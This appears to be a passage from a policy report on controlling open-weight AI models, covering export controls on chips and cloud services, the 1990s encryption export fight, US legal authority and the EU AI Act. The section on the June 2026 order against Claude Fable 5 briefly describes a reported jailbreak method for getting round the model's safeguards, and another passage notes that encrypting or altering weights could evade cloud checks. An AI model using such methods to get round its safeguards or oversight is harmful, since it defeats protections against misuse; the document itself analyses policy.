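Hugging Face's new owner may also affect how willingly it enforces a ban. Stokel-Walker mentions that Nvidia bought the platform. The leading maker of AI chips, an American company, now also owns the main source of open weights, which gives the US government a single firm to pressure. But according to MacCarthy, Nvidia helped lead the campaign to defend open models, and it sells the chips people run them on. It has little reason to remove models that the law allows.

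### What export controls can do after publication

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or persons. Once weights are on public websites abroad, a licence requirement comes too late because they are already available to everyone. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that such controls can still work after the developer has lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

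By contrast, a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in a case that Khawam describes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. If the weights had already been published, the order could have ended Anthropic's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

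Once a model's files are published, a government can still try to control what people need to run them, mainly chips and cloud services. Chips are the better target in one respect, because they are physical and factories make them in limited numbers. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Just Security likewise still sees a use for controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, but doubts that controls can contain AI that spreads through open-weight releases and the developers who adapt them.

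Chip controls work slowly, and they limit a country's total computing power rather than its use of a particular model. A government that wants to stop one dangerous model can't recall the chips it has already allowed abroad. Cloud companies can be more precise, because they can refuse one model or customer and still serve the rest. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for governments to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, and it also draws policymakers' attention to the firms that provide access to models.

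The order to Anthropic may have opened a way to control cloud services. It treated access to a hosted model as an export, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company offering AI-driven cloud products, especially tools that find software vulnerabilities. A bill in Congress would go further. Its text, as quoted in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, defines cloud services to include any that let a customer "operate" an AI model. That definition seems to cover renting American machines to a foreign customer who uses them to run a downloaded model.

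Export controls on cloud computing would fill a different gap from MacCarthy's ban, because they apply to foreign customers and would not stop an American company from running the model in the United States. They work only if the foreign customer has no other source of computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how the US government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, while members of Congress were discussing limits on remote access. Selling the chips would make those limits less effective. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twenty of them can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a Chinese company that owns twenty doesn't need to rent from Amazon to run it.

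### Do very large models make cloud control stronger?

Large models are easier to take out of circulation because more of their users depend on someone else's machines. A ban that covered the cloud companies would hardly affect a model that runs on a laptop, but it would cut off most American users of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The thirty-five H100 chips needed to hold its weights would cost $875,000 at $25,000 each, a common price in 2024, not counting servers, networking and electricity. Few individuals or small companies can pay that, but a government or a well-funded criminal group can.

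The barrier is also lower than that figure suggests. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would shrink the model to 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on eighteen H100s, with some loss of quality. Someone willing to wait can keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but much slower. That would be impractical for an agent that must take thousands of steps, but it may be enough for a person who wants written answers to a few dangerous questions.

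Smaller models can be nearly as useful for many tasks. GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used in July, has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At one byte each, its weights fit on ten H100s. People can also distil some of a large model's abilities into one that needs far less hardware. A ban on the original would have to cover these distilled models too, and a cloud company might not recognise them.

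When a cloud company offers a model as its own service and charges for each request, it knows which model it is running and can drop it at once. When it only rents out machines, it may not know which models its customers run, because they load the files themselves, the files may be encrypted, and the company doesn't normally inspect them. The US government once proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train certain powerful models. Those rules never took effect, and they would not have covered customers who only ran a published model.

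A government could require cloud companies to verify who rents large groups of chips and to search for banned weights. That would probably catch careless users, but others could avoid detection by encrypting the files or altering the weights first. The company might still notice that a new customer had rented forty chips and kept them running continuously. Thousands of lawful businesses do the same, so this would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove that the customer was running a banned model.

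Control through cloud companies is weakest abroad. Hugging Face (2026) promotes open-weight models to governments partly because running them on domestic hardware reduces dependence on foreign clouds. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to offer an alternative. Sharma argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that China gives away the weights to sell the technology around them and make customers dependent on it. If American clouds dropped a Chinese model, some foreign customers would probably move to Chinese clouds, and the US government has less influence over what those clouds run.

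## What did the 1990s controls on cryptography show about stopping publication?

The United States has tried before to restrict the export of software that anyone could copy. For most of the 1990s it required a licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Opponents of limits on open weights still cite those controls. In 2024 a group led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology used court rulings from that period to warn the US government that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

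The State Department put encryption software on its Munitions List, which also covered tanks, radar and body armour. The government mainly worried that if foreign armies, terrorists and drug traffickers could get good encryption, American intelligence agencies could read fewer of their messages.

### PGP leaves the country

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, and gave it away. That June somebody posted it to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and copies spread overseas. Zimmermann consistently said he had not put it on the internet himself, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

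In about 1993, the federal government began investigating how PGP had got abroad, according to Tech Insider's *Zimmermann trying to retrieve rights to PGP from ViaCrypt*. The maximum sentence for exporting it without a licence was 51 months, Arthur reported in The Independent. But Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, noted in *Dubois' correspondence* that no law specified whether posting a file on the internet counted as exporting it, so prosecutors would have had to establish that it did for the first time in a criminal trial.

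On 11 January 1996 the prosecutor, William Keane, dropped the case and declined to say why. He told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," according to a mailing-list post, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996). By then PGP had been abroad for more than four years. The investigation had cost Zimmermann thousands of dollars and may have frightened other programmers, but it could not bring back any copies.

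### The same code on paper

In early 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, needed an export licence. The book printed the source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, for several strong encryption methods. The department replied that it had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. Karn (2000) mocked this distinction in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, since foreigners could type in the code from the book.

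Foreigners could also scan printed code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The foreword warned that exporting the book might be illegal, but international distributors sold it anyway. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described how students at the University of Bremen scanned the pages into about 150 megabytes of images and began converting them to text with character-recognition software. Hortmann planned to keep all the intermediate files to prove that the code came from the book, not from an illegal download.

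Two years later Zimmermann's company designed a book for this purpose. Hoffman (2020) recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that the company printed the source code of PGP 5 in a typeface made for machine reading, because its lawyers believed that exporting a book could not break the law. The code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, which activists took to Norway (The Irish Times, *Publish and be scanned*). About 80 volunteers proofread the scans (*Text Formatting in Literary Works*), and by mid-August 1997 the code was on a University of Oslo website (IEEE Cipher, *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*).

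The book had come out in mid-June, so the law delayed these volunteers by about two months and made them do a great deal of tedious work. People who didn't care about the law didn't have to wait as long. The official download page was meant to block foreign users, but The Irish Times found that a copy had reached a Dutch server while the volunteers were still scanning.

### Three lawsuits and a change of rules

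In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department's new rules settled the question Dubois had raised by counting encryption software posted on the internet as an export, unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners out. Printed code stayed exempt, though the government reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals judge Fletcher (1999) explained that the rules also denied encryption several exceptions that applied to other software, including one for software that people could already get from foreign sources.

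Karn had already gone to court over the floppy disk and lost. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing what the department put on the Munitions List. Karn also invoked the First Amendment, which protects speech from the US government. Richey assumed that it covered the code, but found that the government was restricting the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed. Courts apply a more lenient test to such restrictions. Karn argued that the control achieved nothing because the code was already available abroad. Richey refused to examine this because the President had made a foreign policy judgement, and added that without the control, more encryption products would be available to foreign intelligence targets. After the move to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration.

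Daniel Bernstein did better, at least for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. He meant it partly as a political demonstration. The rules covered encryption but not the hash functions that produce file fingerprints, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, and the academic paper about it. It gave up its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued.

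A district judge ruled for Bernstein twice, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher's opinion compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations, and so treated the requirement for a licence before publication as a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely accept. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, or delay indefinitely by referring the application to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software speech, and it left open whether a licensing system with deadlines and judicial review would be lawful. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought most people wanted encryption code to use rather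 than to read, so exporting it was more like supplying a tool than speaking.

The opinion lasted less than five months. The Justice Department asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges, as Hug (1999) recorded in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules first. Rozenshtein writes that the government then settled with Bernstein, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says that the case went back to the district court, where Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, and that in 2003 the judge ruled that he lacked standing to challenge them. By then the government had told the court that it would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to a press release from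 Bernstein in McCullagh (2002), *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*.

The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, let Americans publish encryption source code online without first getting a licence. Karn let his case end because he had "got everything" he wanted. American software companies, which had complained for years of losing sales to foreign competitors, could also export products with strong encryption much more easily.

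Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a course website, won the only appeal ruling that survived. The Commerce Department had said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also wrote in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) that national security can outweigh that protection, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. No appeals court made a lasting decision that the encryption controls were unconstitutional, and the government loosened them while still defending them.

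### What the controls achieved

The controls failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. A survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, so foreign customers could buy it. The survey doesn't show how many people used these products, or how many of the products would have existed without the controls.

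Most people never looked for strong encryption. They used whatever came with popular American software, and the controls worked on that software for several years. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners a version with only 40 secret bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long, which is far beyond any computer. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days using about 120 workstations. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster.

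So the controls did little to stop people who sought out PGP, but they left many ordinary foreign users with encryption that American agencies could break. MacCarthy wants roughly the same result from a ban on dangerous models.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. In 2015, many browsers and servers still supported the weak export methods, even though the rules that had produced them had ended. That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the network changed the browser's request to ask for an export-grade key, the server sent one, and a bug made some browsers accept it. The attacker could then crack the 512-bit key with about $100 of rented computing and read or alter the traffic.

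In May other researchers announced Logjam, which forced a similar downgrade in a different method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break a connection to one of those servers in about a minute. Both attacks also worked against Americans, so a policy meant to weaken foreigners' security was still weakening security at home fifteen years after the government relaxed it.

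The controls also affected research. Fletcher found in the opinion that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future licence applications. The delays fell mostly on people who asked for permission. PGP went online without a licence and reached other countries at once, while Bernstein, who did ask, spent years in correspondence and litigation over four pages of code.

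### How similar are weights to encryption code?

The table compares encryption code with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| | Encryption code in the 1990s | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Yes, with training in programming | No, beyond seeing a list of numbers |
| Cost of an equivalent | A skilled programmer's time, for a basic program | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars |
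| Size | Under 4 printed pages for Snuffle, 6,000 for PGP 5 | 2.8 terabytes, or about 1.1 billion printed pages |
| Hardware needed | An ordinary personal computer | About 35 H100 chips, or fewer after compression |
| Main use | Protecting the user's own messages | Almost anything, including attack and defence |
| Countries able to supply a substitute | At least 35 besides the United States in 1999 | About four with developers near the frontier |

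Readability matters most in court, because the Bernstein and Junger rulings protected source code on the grounds that programmers read it to learn ideas. But Rozenshtein argues that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by looking at its weights. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unsettled whether weights are protected speech.

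Someone who read the code in *Applied Cryptography* could learn the method and write a new program, so controlling the disk withheld almost nothing that the book had not already revealed. But someone who read even a very detailed paper about a language model would still need the data, chips and money to train one. A government could therefore allow all the papers and still withhold something valuable by blocking the release of the weights.

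Size matters much less than the table suggests. Scanning 1.1 billion pages, an estimate that assumes two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, would be impractical. But the PGP volunteers used paper only because the law exempted books. People who ignored the law used the internet, as anyone would for weights. The Bremen students' 150 megabytes of images would have taken more than eleven hours to send over a fast home modem in 1995, while Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a little over six hours on a one-gigabit connection.

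Governments can try to limit the use of the largest models through the hardware needed to run them, an option they didn't have in the 1990s. PGP ran on computers its users already owned, so no cloud company could refuse to run it.

The difference in use is harder to weigh. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and when someone abroad adopted it, government agencies could no longer read that person's messages. If the controls kept 80% of foreign users on weak encryption, agencies could still read most of what they wanted. Stopping 80% of would-be attackers from using a dangerous model could be much less valuable, since one attacker may be enough to do serious harm. The higher stakes are a reason to try harder to control weights, but a control as leaky as the one on encryption might not be good enough.

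The FREAK and Logjam attacks are also an imperfect comparison for AI models, because a weakened encryption program endangers its own user, while a model that knows less about hacking is only less useful. Such a model may still leave defenders worse off, since they need some of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws.

### Which lessons carry over

Critics of release rules can make a strong case from this history. The US government had a licensing system, criminal penalties and judges who were mostly reluctant to question its security claims until the late 1990s, and it still failed to stop a free program by one programmer. The rules drew many arbitrary lines, such as those between a book and a disk or between a hash function and a cipher, and opponents enjoyed finding ways around them. A rule on weights would also have to define how much someone must alter a banned model before it counts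 as a new one, and whether a smaller model distilled from it is banned too. The rule would slow down law-abiding developers at home, while foreign ones could carry on.

Supporters of release rules can reply that the encryption controls failed for reasons that mostly don't apply to frontier models. The methods were already in textbooks, one person could turn them into a working program, any computer could run it, and companies in dozens of countries sold alternatives. If strong encryption had required a data centre and hundreds of millions of dollars, a licence requirement on the few organisations able to produce it might have kept it scarce for years. Although strong encryption was easy to produce and available abroad, the controls still kept encryption weak in most exported software for much of the decade.

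The supporters are right that a missing frontier model is hard to replace, unlike a missing encryption program. But this difference matters only before publication, because afterwards nobody needs to train a replacement. A licence requirement for weights, as for PGP, has to stop the first upload, because prosecuting the uploader afterwards doesn't remove the copies.

The other lesson that applies to AI is to check what foreigners can already get. The 1990s rules made no exception for encryption already available abroad, and Richey would not consider Karn's evidence that it was. US law now tells officials to weigh foreign development and a control's likely effectiveness when they restrict emerging technologies, and Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would do badly on that test. The result is likely to vary by model. An American ban on publishing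 a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would resemble the ban on Karn's floppy disk, since foreigners could download something better. But banning publication of Claude Fable 5.2's weights would withhold scientific abilities that no foreign developer has yet published.

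## Can the United States government stop the publication of weights?

The United States has no rule that stops an American developer from publishing a model's weights. The government could probably write one, although a court might strike it down. The government can't stop a developer in another country from publishing weights, except by making the model harder to build.

### The exemption for published software

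The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on sending goods, software and technology abroad. These rules don't cover most software that is public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. A company that puts weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download therefore needs no export licence, even if people in China download them.

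Weights count as published, and so fall outside the export rules, only if recipients may pass the files on. Meta's first LLaMA model probably did not count as published, because its licence barred researchers from sharing the files. The rules therefore have the odd effect of covering a developer that shares weights cautiously but not one that gives them to everybody.

Despite the exemption, BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun files are the closer precedent for weights, because a machine uses them and nobody needs to read them. BIS could try to add weights to these exceptions by amending the regulation, without waiting for Congress.

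But Congress has limited what BIS may control. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from government bans. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers, forbids it to control anything that the sanctions law protects, according to the text on govinfo, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this protection as a limit that the export rules lack. The protection has exceptions for material under older export controls, and it is unsettled whether weights are informational materials.

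### Two early decisions to leave open weights alone

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being. The agency had first asked for public comments, and the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the line between open and closed models is somewhat arbitrary and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publication. The agency did not think the evidence justified restrictions yet, but it wanted officials to be ready to act if that changed. Its recommendation came two years before the release of Kimi K3.

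In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced the first US export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Framework created a category, ECCN 4E091, that covered only the weights of closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally have granted licences for close allies and refused them for everyone else, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

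Published weights were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) states that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt.

According to ArentFox Schiff, if the most advanced published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, BIS would not have controlled closed models that took fewer, even those above the 10²⁶ threshold. A company could also have trained the published model further and kept the result closed. It would have needed a licence to export that version only if the extra training exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the original amount. A larger open release would have raised both limits, apparently even if it came from China. Developers in the country with the most lenient release rules could therefore have loosened American controls on American closed models.

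The framework also covered closed weights that foreign companies produced with chips based on American technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this gave companies an incentive to publish their weights. A company in India or Malaysia that had trained a large model on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights abroad privately, but not to publish them.

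Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS has had no specific category for weights since then.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government stopped people from using a frontier model, but it was a closed one. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as its restricted model Mythos 5 but more safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

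Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments did not have to approve such a letter.

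Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote in the letter granting permission that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and future releases, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

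Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. At first, some routine coding requests went to an older model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The company also promised to let the government test future models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

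This settlement was possible only because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. It could switch them off within hours, bring one back for a hundred customers, and add a filter before readmitting the rest. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it couldn't have done any of this to the copies people had downloaded. The order was also a blunt response to a reported flaw, since it cut off every American customer.

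### Was hosted access an export?

The government's legal case was weaker than its practical success suggests. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export unless the customers also received the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked authority over remote access.

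Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

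Commerce's best argument would probably be that access to a hosted model gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

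The same essay says that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves probably would count as releasing technology. The government therefore has a stronger legal basis for controlling private transfers of weights than for controlling hosted access, but the published-software exemption removes that basis once a developer makes the weights available to everyone. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed this exemption for Fable, which seems doubtful because people could use Fable but could not get a copy.

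The outcome is less clear if Commerce writes to an American developer before the developer uploads the weights. The exemption covers software that somebody "has" made public, so the government could argue that weights remain subject to export controls until they are uploaded. The developer would reply that the exemption is meant to let people publish without asking for permission. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned the same committee that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer did not cooperate with the government before release. A developer with government contracts might well delay a release after receiving such a letter, even if the letter was unlawful.

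### Review, proposed bans and the September accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review, under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration had exempted American open-weight models and had no plans to publish the review framework.

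The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because reviewers have to catch any problem in an open-weight model before its release, whereas Anthropic could still withdraw Fable afterwards.

The administration was meanwhile considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by 24 July it seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods or technology to a listed company, but a listing doesn't prohibit Americans from downloading what the company publishes. It might slow the company's next model by limiting its access to chips. BIS had not added any companies to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures S&P Global reported in July.

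Truth on the Market points out that, by the government's own account, the misconduct involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not the publication of weights. A sanction for smuggling would apply equally to a Chinese company that kept its model closed. It would punish some developers of open-weight models without setting a rule about release.

Much of the American AI industry opposed restrictions on open weights. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter organised by Nvidia, companies argued that closed models can also fail or leak, and that open weights let more people find and repair flaws. According to Masnick's *open weights* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days after its release, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it also opposed a ban, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused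 the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

The government decided against a ban that summer. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed, under the accord's timetable, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all publish some weights. Auditors might persuade one of them to hold back a dangerous model, but the accord does not give the government power to forbid its release.

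### Are weights speech?

If BIS removed the exemption for weights, an American developer could challenge the change under the First Amendment. The outcome is uncertain because the court rulings on encryption from the 1990s protected source code that programmers could read, whereas nobody can learn much by reading weights. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models deserve protection anyway, because developers build them from human expression to model it. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling reason for the rule and use the narrowest means of achieving its aim.

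Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that ChatGPT's answers are not really messages from one human to another, because if ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree. But it accepts that some laws on AI systems or their weights could still violate the First Amendment.

Courts may not always need to decide whether weights are speech. They can ask, as the judge did about Philip Karn's floppy disk, whether the government is restricting the files for what they do or for what they express. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) lists this distinction among the main issues. A court would probably apply a more lenient test to a rule against publishing models that can design a dangerous virus, because that rule concerns what the models do. A rule against models that defend the Chinese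 government would restrict opinions, so it would face strict scrutiny if weights, or the answers they produce, count as speech.

A licence requirement raises a further problem because it is a prior restraint, like the encryption rules that the judges in Daniel Bernstein's case rejected in 1999. Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts eventually treat weights as speech. To meet the Bernstein judges' objections, the system would need published criteria for granting licences, a short deadline for officials to decide and a right for developers to appeal to a judge.

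Those protections would give the government somewhat less flexibility, especially if it learned of a new danger the day before a release. But they would make a refusal easier to defend in court, and developers would know in advance what standard their models had to meet. The June order had none of these protections. Commerce sent it privately, without a published standard or a deadline for lifting it. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a clear and transparent process.

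Someone also has to sue before a court can rule on an order not to publish. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, asked who outside the AI companies would have legal standing to do so, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated. If a large developer responded to an order not to publish in the same way, a researcher or a customer might have to bring the challenge.

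### Weights first published abroad

The government's powers depend on who is acting and where. The table summarises the position in early December 2026.

| Action | What the US government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An American company privately sends weights abroad | Require a licence, by a letter to the company | No specific export category for weights |
| An American company offers hosted access to foreigners | Require a licence, as it did in June | Access may not be an export |
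| An American company publishes weights | Try to narrow the exemption for published software | Free speech and the protection of informational materials |
| A Chinese company publishes weights | Restrict its supply of American chips and technology | The company can still upload the files |
| Americans download or host Chinese weights | Try to restrict dealings with the Chinese developer | Free speech and the protection of informational materials |

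A future rule could revive the control on foreign models that depend on American chip technology, without the exemption for open weights. A Chinese company that trained on Nvidia chips would then break US law by publishing its model's weights without a licence. The threat of fines or sanctions might deter a company that wanted American customers or investors, but it would have little effect on one that expected sanctions anyway.

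The government could act against companies in the United States that host or run Chinese models. A 2019 executive order allows it to restrict technology from foreign adversaries. But that order is based on the same emergency powers law that protects informational materials, so a ban on downloading weights could fail even if a ban on paying Moonshot for hosted access succeeded. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law.

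A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, because Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from foreign countries. An American researcher could use that ruling to challenge a ban on downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro if weights are speech. Otherwise, Congress could probably forbid the download.

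## What do the European Union and China require before weights are published?

In the European Union, a developer does not need permission to publish a frontier model's weights, but it has to test the model and reduce the serious risks it finds. Since 16 October 2026, China has required developers of its largest models to register with the government, which seems to take a week at most. Both governments also have powers that could stop people from obtaining a model, though the EU's would probably come too late to affect copies people have already made.

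### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, as large language models can. The Act still applies if a company gives the model away in the course of business. Moonshot and Amazon therefore have the same duties as Mistral in Paris when they put weights on Hugging Face for Europeans to download.

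Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model the information they need. Finally, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the two kinds of documentation. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, since the weights alone reveal neither.

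Some well-known open-weight models probably don't qualify. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, excluded licences that allow only research use or that require some commercial users to get a separate licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because it requires larger resellers to sign a separate agreement.

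### When the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight used for each fragment of text. A model that uses 56 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments would need 6 × (5.6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁵ operations. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each fragment, so total size alone doesn't show whether a model passes the threshold. But with that much text, Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass it by using just 2% of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time. The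 models that matter most in the debate over open weights are therefore likely to lose the exemption.

Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These last two duties suit closed models better, because a developer that has published its weights no longer needs to protect them from theft and may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer.

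The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing long before a training run ends, so the Commission should normally hear about a model before its release. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially important for models planned for open release, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

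In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes the tests in more detail and asks developers to report the results to its AI Office around the time of release. Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

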